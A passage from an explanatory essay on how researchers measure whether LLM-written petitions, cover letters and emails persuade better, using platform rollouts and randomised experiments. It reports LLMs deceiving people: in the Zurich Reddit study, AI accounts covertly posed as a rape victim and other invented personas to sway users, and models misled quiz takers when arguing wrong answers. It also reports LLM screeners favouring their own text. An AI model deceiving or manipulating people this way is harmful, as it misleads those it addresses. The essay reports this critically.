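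Corpus and colleagues also looked for a benefit among the 2,697 writers whose first petition got no comment within 30 days, because earlier experiments had found that LLMs help weak performers most. Those with access did no better on their second petition than those without it.

### Comments depend on how widely people share a petition

Few people browse Change.org looking for something to sign. Corpus and colleagues cite research showing that petitions get most of their support through social media, news coverage and links from friends. A petition's success therefore depends on the writer's promotion as well as the text. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who let a tool write their petition may feel less ownership of it and share it less.

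Having fewer readers could hide a real gain in persuasiveness. If 20 people open a petition and each has a 2% chance of leaving a comment, the petition has a 33% chance of getting at least one. If the tool raised each reader's chance to 2.4% but the writer shared the petition less, so that only 16 people opened it, the chance of getting at least one comment would fall to 32%, even though the text persuaded each reader better.

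The loss of promotion is part of the effect for someone deciding whether to use the tool, but not for a researcher studying whether LLM-written text is more persuasive. To separate persuasiveness from promotion, the researcher would need Change.org's counts of how many people opened each petition. She would also need abandoned drafts, because the tool may have led some people to publish petitions they would otherwise have given up on.

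### Logged clicks on Freelancer.com

Employers on Freelancer.com post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a cover letter. The study counts a callback when an employer then starts a private chat with a worker. On April 19, 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that writes a letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had the button or had pressed it. Workers chose their own plans, so access was not random. However, the site had not announced the tool in advance, and sales of the more expensive plans stayed stable after the launch.

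Cui and colleagues compared 3,853 workers with access and 14,395 without it, using 2.4 million applications from January to September 2023. Workers with access sent about 19 applications in a typical active week, compared with two for the others. Before the tool launched, their letters were only slightly more tailored to the job, and their callback rate was 8.6%, compared with 7.2% for workers without access.

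Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by comparing the words in each letter with those in the job post, giving more weight to rare words. The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1. For a job that involved adding a scrolling section to a website, an LLM-assisted letter that restated the task scored 0.54, and a generic letter scored 0.001.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Effect of access | Effect of use |
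|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring score | 0.109 | +0.021 | +0.177 |
| Callback rate | 7.37% | +0.38 points | +3.22 points |

The 0.38-point increase is a 5.2% relative rise in the callback rate. Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of using the tool by treating access as an instrument, which amounts to the same division as for Change.org. Their two estimates, 0.38 points for access and 3.22 points for use, imply that access raised the share of letters written with the tool by about 12 percentage points (0.38 / 3.22 = 0.118). Workers without access could not use the tool, so the share to subtract is zero.

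The division makes the effect look larger but adds no evidence. The 95% interval for the effect of use runs from about 0.1 to 6.3 points, so it only just excludes zero, like the interval for access. The division also assumes that the button did not affect letters written without it. That assumption could fail if workers copied phrases from an old draft into a new letter, or spent the time they saved on the applications they cared about most. Either would improve letters that the site logged as unassisted, making the estimated effect of use too large.

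The result mostly describes drafts that workers barely changed, since they sent over 75% of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking. When the same worker spent an extra 3.2 minutes editing a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, so this doesn't show that editing helped.

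### GPT-4 and other tools the site could not see

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, five weeks before Freelancer.com launched its button. GPT-4 cost $20 a month, and workers who already paid for a better plan on the site may have been more willing than others to buy it, so their callbacks could have risen even without the button.

Cui and colleagues adjust for this by letting the gap between workers with and without access shift once when GPT-4 came out, and counting only the further change after the button's launch. This lowers the estimated effect of access on callbacks from 0.78 to 0.38 points. The adjustment works only if GPT-4's effect had settled within about a month. If subscribers kept taking up GPT-4 over the summer, the button's estimated effect would include some of GPT-4's.

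Cui and colleagues also tested how far their results depend on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The first-month gain in tailoring would hold even if the groups' trends diverged 38% more than they ever did before the launch. The callback gain would not hold even if they diverged only as much as they had before, so Cui and colleagues call it suggestive. In the abstract of an earlier version, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) wrote without qualification that access "raised callback rates", so older citations of the study may overstate its findings.

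Outside tools also change what the effect of use means. The log records a letter written with ChatGPT as unassisted. If a third of the 12-point rise in use came from workers who would otherwise have asked ChatGPT for a similar letter, access would have raised LLM use by only 8 points, and the effect of using any LLM would be 0.38 divided by 0.08, or nearly 5 points. The published estimate of 3.22 points measures the effect of using the button instead of whatever the worker would otherwise have done, which became more likely to involve an LLM as ChatGPT spread.

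### A gain for one applicant can be a loss for another

Comparing workers in the same market also leaves out the effects workers have on one another. Suppose employers reply to 8 of every 100 applications however good the letters are, and half of the applications come from workers with a writing tool. If the tool raises those workers' reply rate to 9%, the rate for everyone else must fall to 7%. The comparison shows a 2-point benefit, but half of that is the other workers' loss. Once everyone has the tool, the rate is 8% for all workers, so no one benefits.

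Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. A worker can still use the 2-point estimate to decide whether to press the button, but a platform can't use it to decide whether to give the button to everyone. The Change.org study handles this better because it compares whole countries. If petitions in one country compete for the same readers, that country's average includes the petitions that lost readers as well as those that gained them.

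Employers on Freelancer.com also changed their behaviour. Before the button was introduced, a letter with a tailoring score one standard deviation higher had about a 0.5 percentage point better chance of a callback. Afterwards that advantage was 52% smaller, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues conclude that employers relied less on letters and more on work histories, which an LLM can't easily improve.

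That shift may explain part of the callback gain. Workers with access had an average reputation score of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the rest. If employers began to care more about reputation for any reason, workers with access would have gained even if the button did nothing. Based on the published coefficients, I estimate that this change would widen the callback gap by about 0.2 points, more than half of the 0.38 points. This estimate is rough, and the influence could also run the other way. Reputation may seem to matter more because the button helped workers who had better reputations.

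### Why tailored letters lose their value

Economists have a standard explanation for why employers would stop rewarding a good letter once a tool can write it. Writing a tailored letter takes effort, and capable workers find that effort easier or more worthwhile, so the letter signals ability even if the employer doesn't care about the writing itself.

Suppose half of all applicants are capable. Without an LLM, 60% of the capable ones and 20% of the others write a tailored letter. A tailored letter then comes from a capable applicant 75% of the time, compared with 33% for a generic letter. The first weak applicant to get a writing tool gains a lot by moving from the 33% group to the 75% group. But once 90% of capable applicants and 80% of the others send tailored letters, only 53% of those letters come from capable applicants, and an employer who notices this has little reason to prefer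 tailored letters. Capable applicants who used to write good letters themselves are worse off, although their letters are as good as before.

Parts of this pattern appear in the data. Cui and colleagues found that the tool improved tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters had been generic. The value of tailoring fell more among employers who had hired on the site before (51%) than among newcomers (28%), perhaps because the experienced employers noticed the change. It also fell 36% for letters written without the tool, which fits with employers beginning to discount all tailored letters, although some of those letters probably came from ChatGPT.

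For letters written with the tool, the fall in how well tailoring scores predicted callbacks was 70%. Employers may have recognised the tool's style. Another possible explanation is that a tool can score highly by repeating the job post, without showing that the worker understands the job. Tailoring scores would then predict callbacks less well even if employers rewarded real understanding as much as before.

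The 52% fall also comes from a comparison over time, with no separate market that lacked LLMs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on the same site over a longer period and found that the advantage of a tailored letter began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, months before the button appeared. The button probably sped up the change without causing all of it.

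Persuasiveness also became a weaker predictor of responses on Change.org, outside the context of hiring. Before the platform added its writing tool, each extra point on the students' persuasiveness scale was associated with 2.4 times the odds of a comment, compared with only about 1.2 times afterwards. Readers may have become harder to impress. Or a well-argued petition may once have been a sign of a committed writer who would also promote it, which is no longer true if a tool can write one from a single sentence.

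### A market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert had an LLM grade application letters on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. They gave no credit for tailoring if a letter was copied from the worker's other applications. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better on this scale raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their asking price by $25.67, on jobs paying $30 to $250. From March 2024, it raised the chance as much as lowering the price by $14.85.

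Their data also show that before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and workers with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, a tailored letter no longer predicted a good rating. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

The average job in their data also attracted more applications after ChatGPT, 63 compared with 29 before, so employers had less time for each. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers can receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, which makes any information beyond the price valuable.

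To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. In the model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter, and effort costs capable workers less. Employers see the price, the letter and the worker's record, and hire whoever seems the best value. Galdin and Silbert estimated each worker's ability and costs from real prices and application times, and then removed the letters from the model:

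| Outcome | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% |

Without letters, workers compete mainly on price. More able workers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they can't always match the lowest offers. These figures describe an extreme case, because real letters kept some of their value in 2024. They also depend on the model's assumption that effort reveals ability.

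Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost information, because neither total hiring nor wages changed in the five months after the button's launch. Galdin and Silbert are less optimistic, estimating that a worker's record and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Both studies can be right, because total hiring can stay the same while employers choose less able workers.

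In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a model to show that giving applicants generative AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. Losing the signal might help, for example, if employers had been rejecting good programmers because of their poor English.

### Suspicious readers and automated ones

People may also judge a message more harshly because they think an LLM wrote it. Corpus and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why better-rated petitions did not get more support. They have doubts, since Change.org did not tell readers about the tool during the eleven weeks they studied, although readers might have recognised the style. The site has since promoted the tool heavily, and by early 2026 some visitors to its home page could start a petition only with the tool's help, so the same text might do worse now than in 2023.

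*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. LLMs improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but applicants did not get more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

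Readers can also wrongly suspect good writers of using an LLM. If readers discount every polished message, the gap in persuasiveness between LLM-assisted and human-written ones may hardly change.

Some recipients now use LLMs to read messages, and these LLMs may favour the kind of text that people have learned to distrust. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several LLMs rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, then asked the same models to choose between versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even when the study adjusted for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields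 such as sales and accounting.

Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the preference may differ today. It also depends on how the employer sets up the screening. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

An employer that switches from human to automated screening could therefore make LLM-assisted applications more successful, even if the applications themselves stay the same. A preference for particular models would have a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3 favoured résumés it had written over those written by two other models, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference between its own and other models' work. To interpret callbacks from such employers, a researcher would need to know which model, if any, screened each application and which helped write it.

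## Experiments that assign authorship at random

When a platform releases a writing tool in stages, people with and without it may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. An experimenter can avoid this by randomly assigning which messages an LLM writes. The experimenter then knows whether an LLM wrote each message, and people do not choose for themselves whether to use one.

An experiment that randomly assigns finished messages replaces people's own decisions with chance, so it can't show who would have chosen to use an LLM, how they would have edited its draft, or how many more messages they would have sent because writing had become easier. An experiment that randomly offers people an LLM tool keeps more of this behaviour.

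### Messages shown to paid participants

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. The researchers randomly assigned these quiz takers to work alone, while chatting with a human persuader, or while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also randomized whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. (Older citations list the paper under Schoenegger, its earlier lead author.)

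Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Many would have chosen that answer anyway, so it helps to compare them with people who took the quiz alone:

| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
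|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

If no argument ever backfired, Claude persuaded 41% (12.2 / 29.8) of the people who would otherwise have answered wrongly, compared with 26% for human persuaders. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude misled about 22% of those who would have been right, compared with 11% for humans.

These figures compare a model working alone with people working alone, since the rules banned participants from using AI. An LLM-assisted complaint, by contrast, usually combines a customer's facts with a model's wording. Claude also wrote more than the humans did, about 70 words per question compared with 14, which may explain part of its lead.

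Claude's lead also shrank by roughly one point per question, from about 13 points on the first. Quiz takers became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers, but their willingness did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. A bank employee who reads hundreds of LLM-assisted complaints could similarly learn to discount them, which an experiment with one message per reader would miss.

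The best recent summary of such comparisons is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that LLMs were more persuasive than humans by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the studies' results, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular use. An earlier review by Huang and Wang, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found parity across 121 experiments, but it covered all kinds of AI communicators.

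Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only one of the 12 estimates, from the quiz experiment, measured behaviour. When they analysed model, topic and format together, LLMs did much worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. That would matter for complaints and cover letters, which are single messages, but the analysis fits five predictors to 12 data points. It also implies that GPT-3 persuaded better than GPT-4, which is another reason not to rely on it.

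Experiments with newer models mostly favour the LLM. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed to raise money for a charity the firm had worked for. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus, and the AI raised about 15 pence more than the canvassers. The canvassers had to type, though, and their usual skill is talking to people.

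Single LLM-written messages can also be persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) had participants read charity appeals and divide a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5's appeals outperformed human ones, including those by writers paid to raise as much as possible.

These experiments improve on ratings by measuring behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes did not track effects on behaviour. Researchers who measure only attitudes may therefore pick the wrong message. Still, giving away part of a bonus received minutes earlier costs a participant less than a refund costs a bank.

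Most of these studies compare fully human text with fully generated text. Niu, Wang and colleagues also tested common mixtures of the two in *AI helps until you say it does*. Fundraising letters raised donations by similar amounts whether an AI wrote them, a human edited an AI's draft, or an AI edited a human's draft. The effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed the AI's role, even if the AI had only edited the letter. The benefit of LLM help in the field may therefore depend on whether readers suspect it.

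### Messages sent to real receivers

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the letters, on issues such as gun control and taxes, and GPT-3 wrote the others after training on the students' letters. Legislators replied to the GPT-3 letters less often, by 2 percentage points overall and by up to about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. GPT-3 made mistakes that newer models rarely make, such as introducing "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father. A reply also shows only that an office thought the letter worth answering, not that the letter changed the legislator's mind.

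Sales are a better outcome, because customers spend their own money. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran three randomised trials with the 27,500 email subscribers of Wine Access, an online wine shop, according to Chicago Booth. In one, they compared emails by the company's own writers with emails by an LLM trained on five years of the company's most successful emails. Both performed similarly, but the LLM's emails cost far less to produce. Professional copywriters are hard to match, so an LLM could still greatly help customers who rarely write formal letters.

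*Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) reports an experiment on people's ordinary work email. Over three weeks, 121 employees of six companies sent 16,880 emails under three conditions in random order: writing unaided, having GPT-5 rewrite their text playfully, and having GPT-5 rewrite it professionally. The senders had their own reasons for writing, so the experiment is closer to real LLM use. Neither kind of rewriting directly changed how often recipients opened or answered the emails, or how quickly they replied.

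Ben-Zion and Lazebnik also report an indirect effect. Playful rewriting made emails more positive, and senders with more positive emails got more opens and replies. This is weaker evidence because they randomised the rewriting but not the positivity, and cheerful senders may have friendlier colleagues. Positivity also predicted opening, which is odd because recipients decide whether to open an email before they read most of it.

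### The covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted LLM-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Someone whose view changes awards the comment a "delta", which is an unusually direct record of persuasion. The readers didn't know they were in an experiment.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these rates:

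| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| LLM given the poster's inferred age, gender, politics and other traits | 18.0% |
| LLM given only the post | 16.8% |
| LLM trained on past winning comments | 9.0% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% |

The study randomised only the comparison between its three LLM versions, not the one behind the widely shared claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people. The human figure comes from what users chose to write on posts they picked themselves. For the LLM replies, the researchers skipped posts that needed recent knowledge, generated 16 drafts for each remaining post and published the one that an LLM judge rated highest.

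They also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and deletions were equally common in each group, the highest rate would fall from 18% to about 8%. That is still three times the human baseline, so deletions alone probably don't explain the gap. The LLM accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of the persuasion may have come from these lies, which a human could also tell.

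The forum's users had not consented, and the researchers admitted breaking its rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was important enough to justify it. A university ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that after the moderators complained, the committee told them that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate, but that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university then said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

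The need for realism doesn't settle the matter, because there were other ways to get it. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who approach them first. A real author can also randomise her own writing, as in the registered trial *AI in Writing*. Its author will randomise how much AI she uses in each post on LinkedIn or X, and will tell her followers after the study ends. Until then, they won't know how much AI went into each post, but nobody will pretend to be someone else. The trial covers only one author and measures engagement, which is a poor proxy for persuasion.

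### Why survey results shrink in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, shows how much the setting can matter. The experiment's 3,160 participants gave consent and were told in advance that they might see persuasive content. A chatbot that slipped in arguments about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another randomly chosen group, a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic, held as part of a survey, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The effects on support for a payment of $1,500 a month were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

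The difference is partly due to exposure. The chatbot found an opportunity to persuade in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw the topic mentioned. Being assigned to the persuasive chatbot raised the chance of receiving at least one persuasive argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect among people who received one because of the assignment is about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the survey effect. The arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the survey. The survey also measured attitudes right after the conversation, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

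How much of this carries over depends on who receives the message. The chance that a message is never read should matter little for bank complaints, since an employee has to deal with each one, but it matters much more for petitions, which most people never open.

### Offers of a writing tool to real senders

A platform can randomise the offer of a tool and let people decide whether and how to use it. Before generative tools were common, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton did this with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Some got software that suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of their résumés. Those who got it were 8% more likely to be hired, and the researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied with them. But the software only corrected what people had written. An LLM can write the whole text and add new claims, so its effect could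 be larger or smaller.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), researchers emailed a randomly selected group of scientists a private link to LLM feedback on their preprints. In that group, 4.4% of the papers were later revised, compared with 3.9% in the control group. A revision doesn't show that the paper persuaded anyone. The researchers also had no log of what the scientists did in other programs, so they estimated later LLM use with alpha. Randomly offering LLM help doesn't provide authorship labels unless the tool records its use.

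In *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* (2025), Chu and Huang had an LLM rewrite job referral requests from Blind, a forum for tech workers. They report that the predicted success rate of weaker requests rose by 14%, from 39.2% to 44.7%. The predictions come from a model trained on earlier posts, and this model ranks a successful request above an unsuccessful one 68% of the time. The study isn't a trial, because no forum user saw the rewritten requests.

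Part of the pattern may also be a statistical artefact. With the basic version of the tool, predicted success rose by 3.4 points for weaker requests and fell by 3.4 points for stronger ones, so the average didn't change. Rewriting that only randomly changed the features the model scores would have the same effect, because extreme scores tend to move towards the average. A better version raised the average by 2.8 points, but it showed the LLM examples that the scoring model had rated highly. Chu and Huang acknowledge these limits and propose testing the tool on real users, including those who reject its suggestions.

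### What each design measures

| What chance decides | What the comparison measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which message a paid participant reads | How the researchers' LLM text affects people paid to read it | Real stakes, real senders, and whether anyone would read the message |
| Which message a real receiver gets | How the researchers' LLM text affects ordinary responses | How real senders prompt and edit, unless the LLM rewrites their own drafts |
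| Whether a sender must use an LLM | The average effect over everyone assigned | Who would choose to use it |
| Whether a sender is offered a tool | The effect of access and, with logs, the effect of use | LLM use outside the tool, and effects on other senders |

An experiment that requires people to use a tool can give a different result from one that only offers it, even if both are well run, because the people who accept the offer may gain more or less from the tool than those who decline.

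### Filling both columns with a random offer

The hypothetical writing button on the CFPB's complaint form would provide both authorship and response data, which large datasets lack. The bureau would log which customers had the button, who pressed it and what generated text they kept, and the bank's response would be the outcome.

Low uptake means such an experiment needs a much larger sample. In the earlier example, the effect of access was only 1 percentage point because a fifth of customers pressed the button. Detecting that effect reliably from a base of 40% takes about 38,000 complaints in each group, compared with about 1,500 if everyone pressed the button. The bureau receives enough complaints to do this easily, but a small charity could not.

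The bureau should count successes per person who opened the form, because the button can change who goes on to complain. Suppose 1,000 people in each group open the form. Without the button, 500 complain and 200 win relief, a success rate of 40% per complaint. With the button, another 100 people complain, most of them with weak cases, and 20 of them win. The rate per complaint falls to 36.7% (220 out of 600), although nobody's chances got worse and 20 more people got relief. The rate per person who opened the form rises from 20% to 22%.

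To isolate the effect of the writing, it could offer the button only after customers have finished a draft and committed to sending it. It would then also have their original drafts. But this version would miss people who complain only if the tool writes the first draft for them.

Customers can still use ChatGPT in another window. As on Freelancer.com, an estimate based only on logged use could therefore understate the benefit of using an LLM. The bureau could run a detector on both groups to estimate the real difference in LLM use between them. False flags would affect both groups about equally and mostly cancel out, but missed LLM text would still make the difference look too small.

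Effects between senders are harder to measure. To test whether the button makes banks distrust polished letters, the bureau could offer it to most customers of some randomly chosen banks and to few customers of others, then compare the banks' overall relief rates. The precision of that comparison would depend on the number of banks rather than the number of complaints. A few large companies, above all the credit bureaus, receive most of the complaints, so even millions of complaints could leave the answer uncertain.
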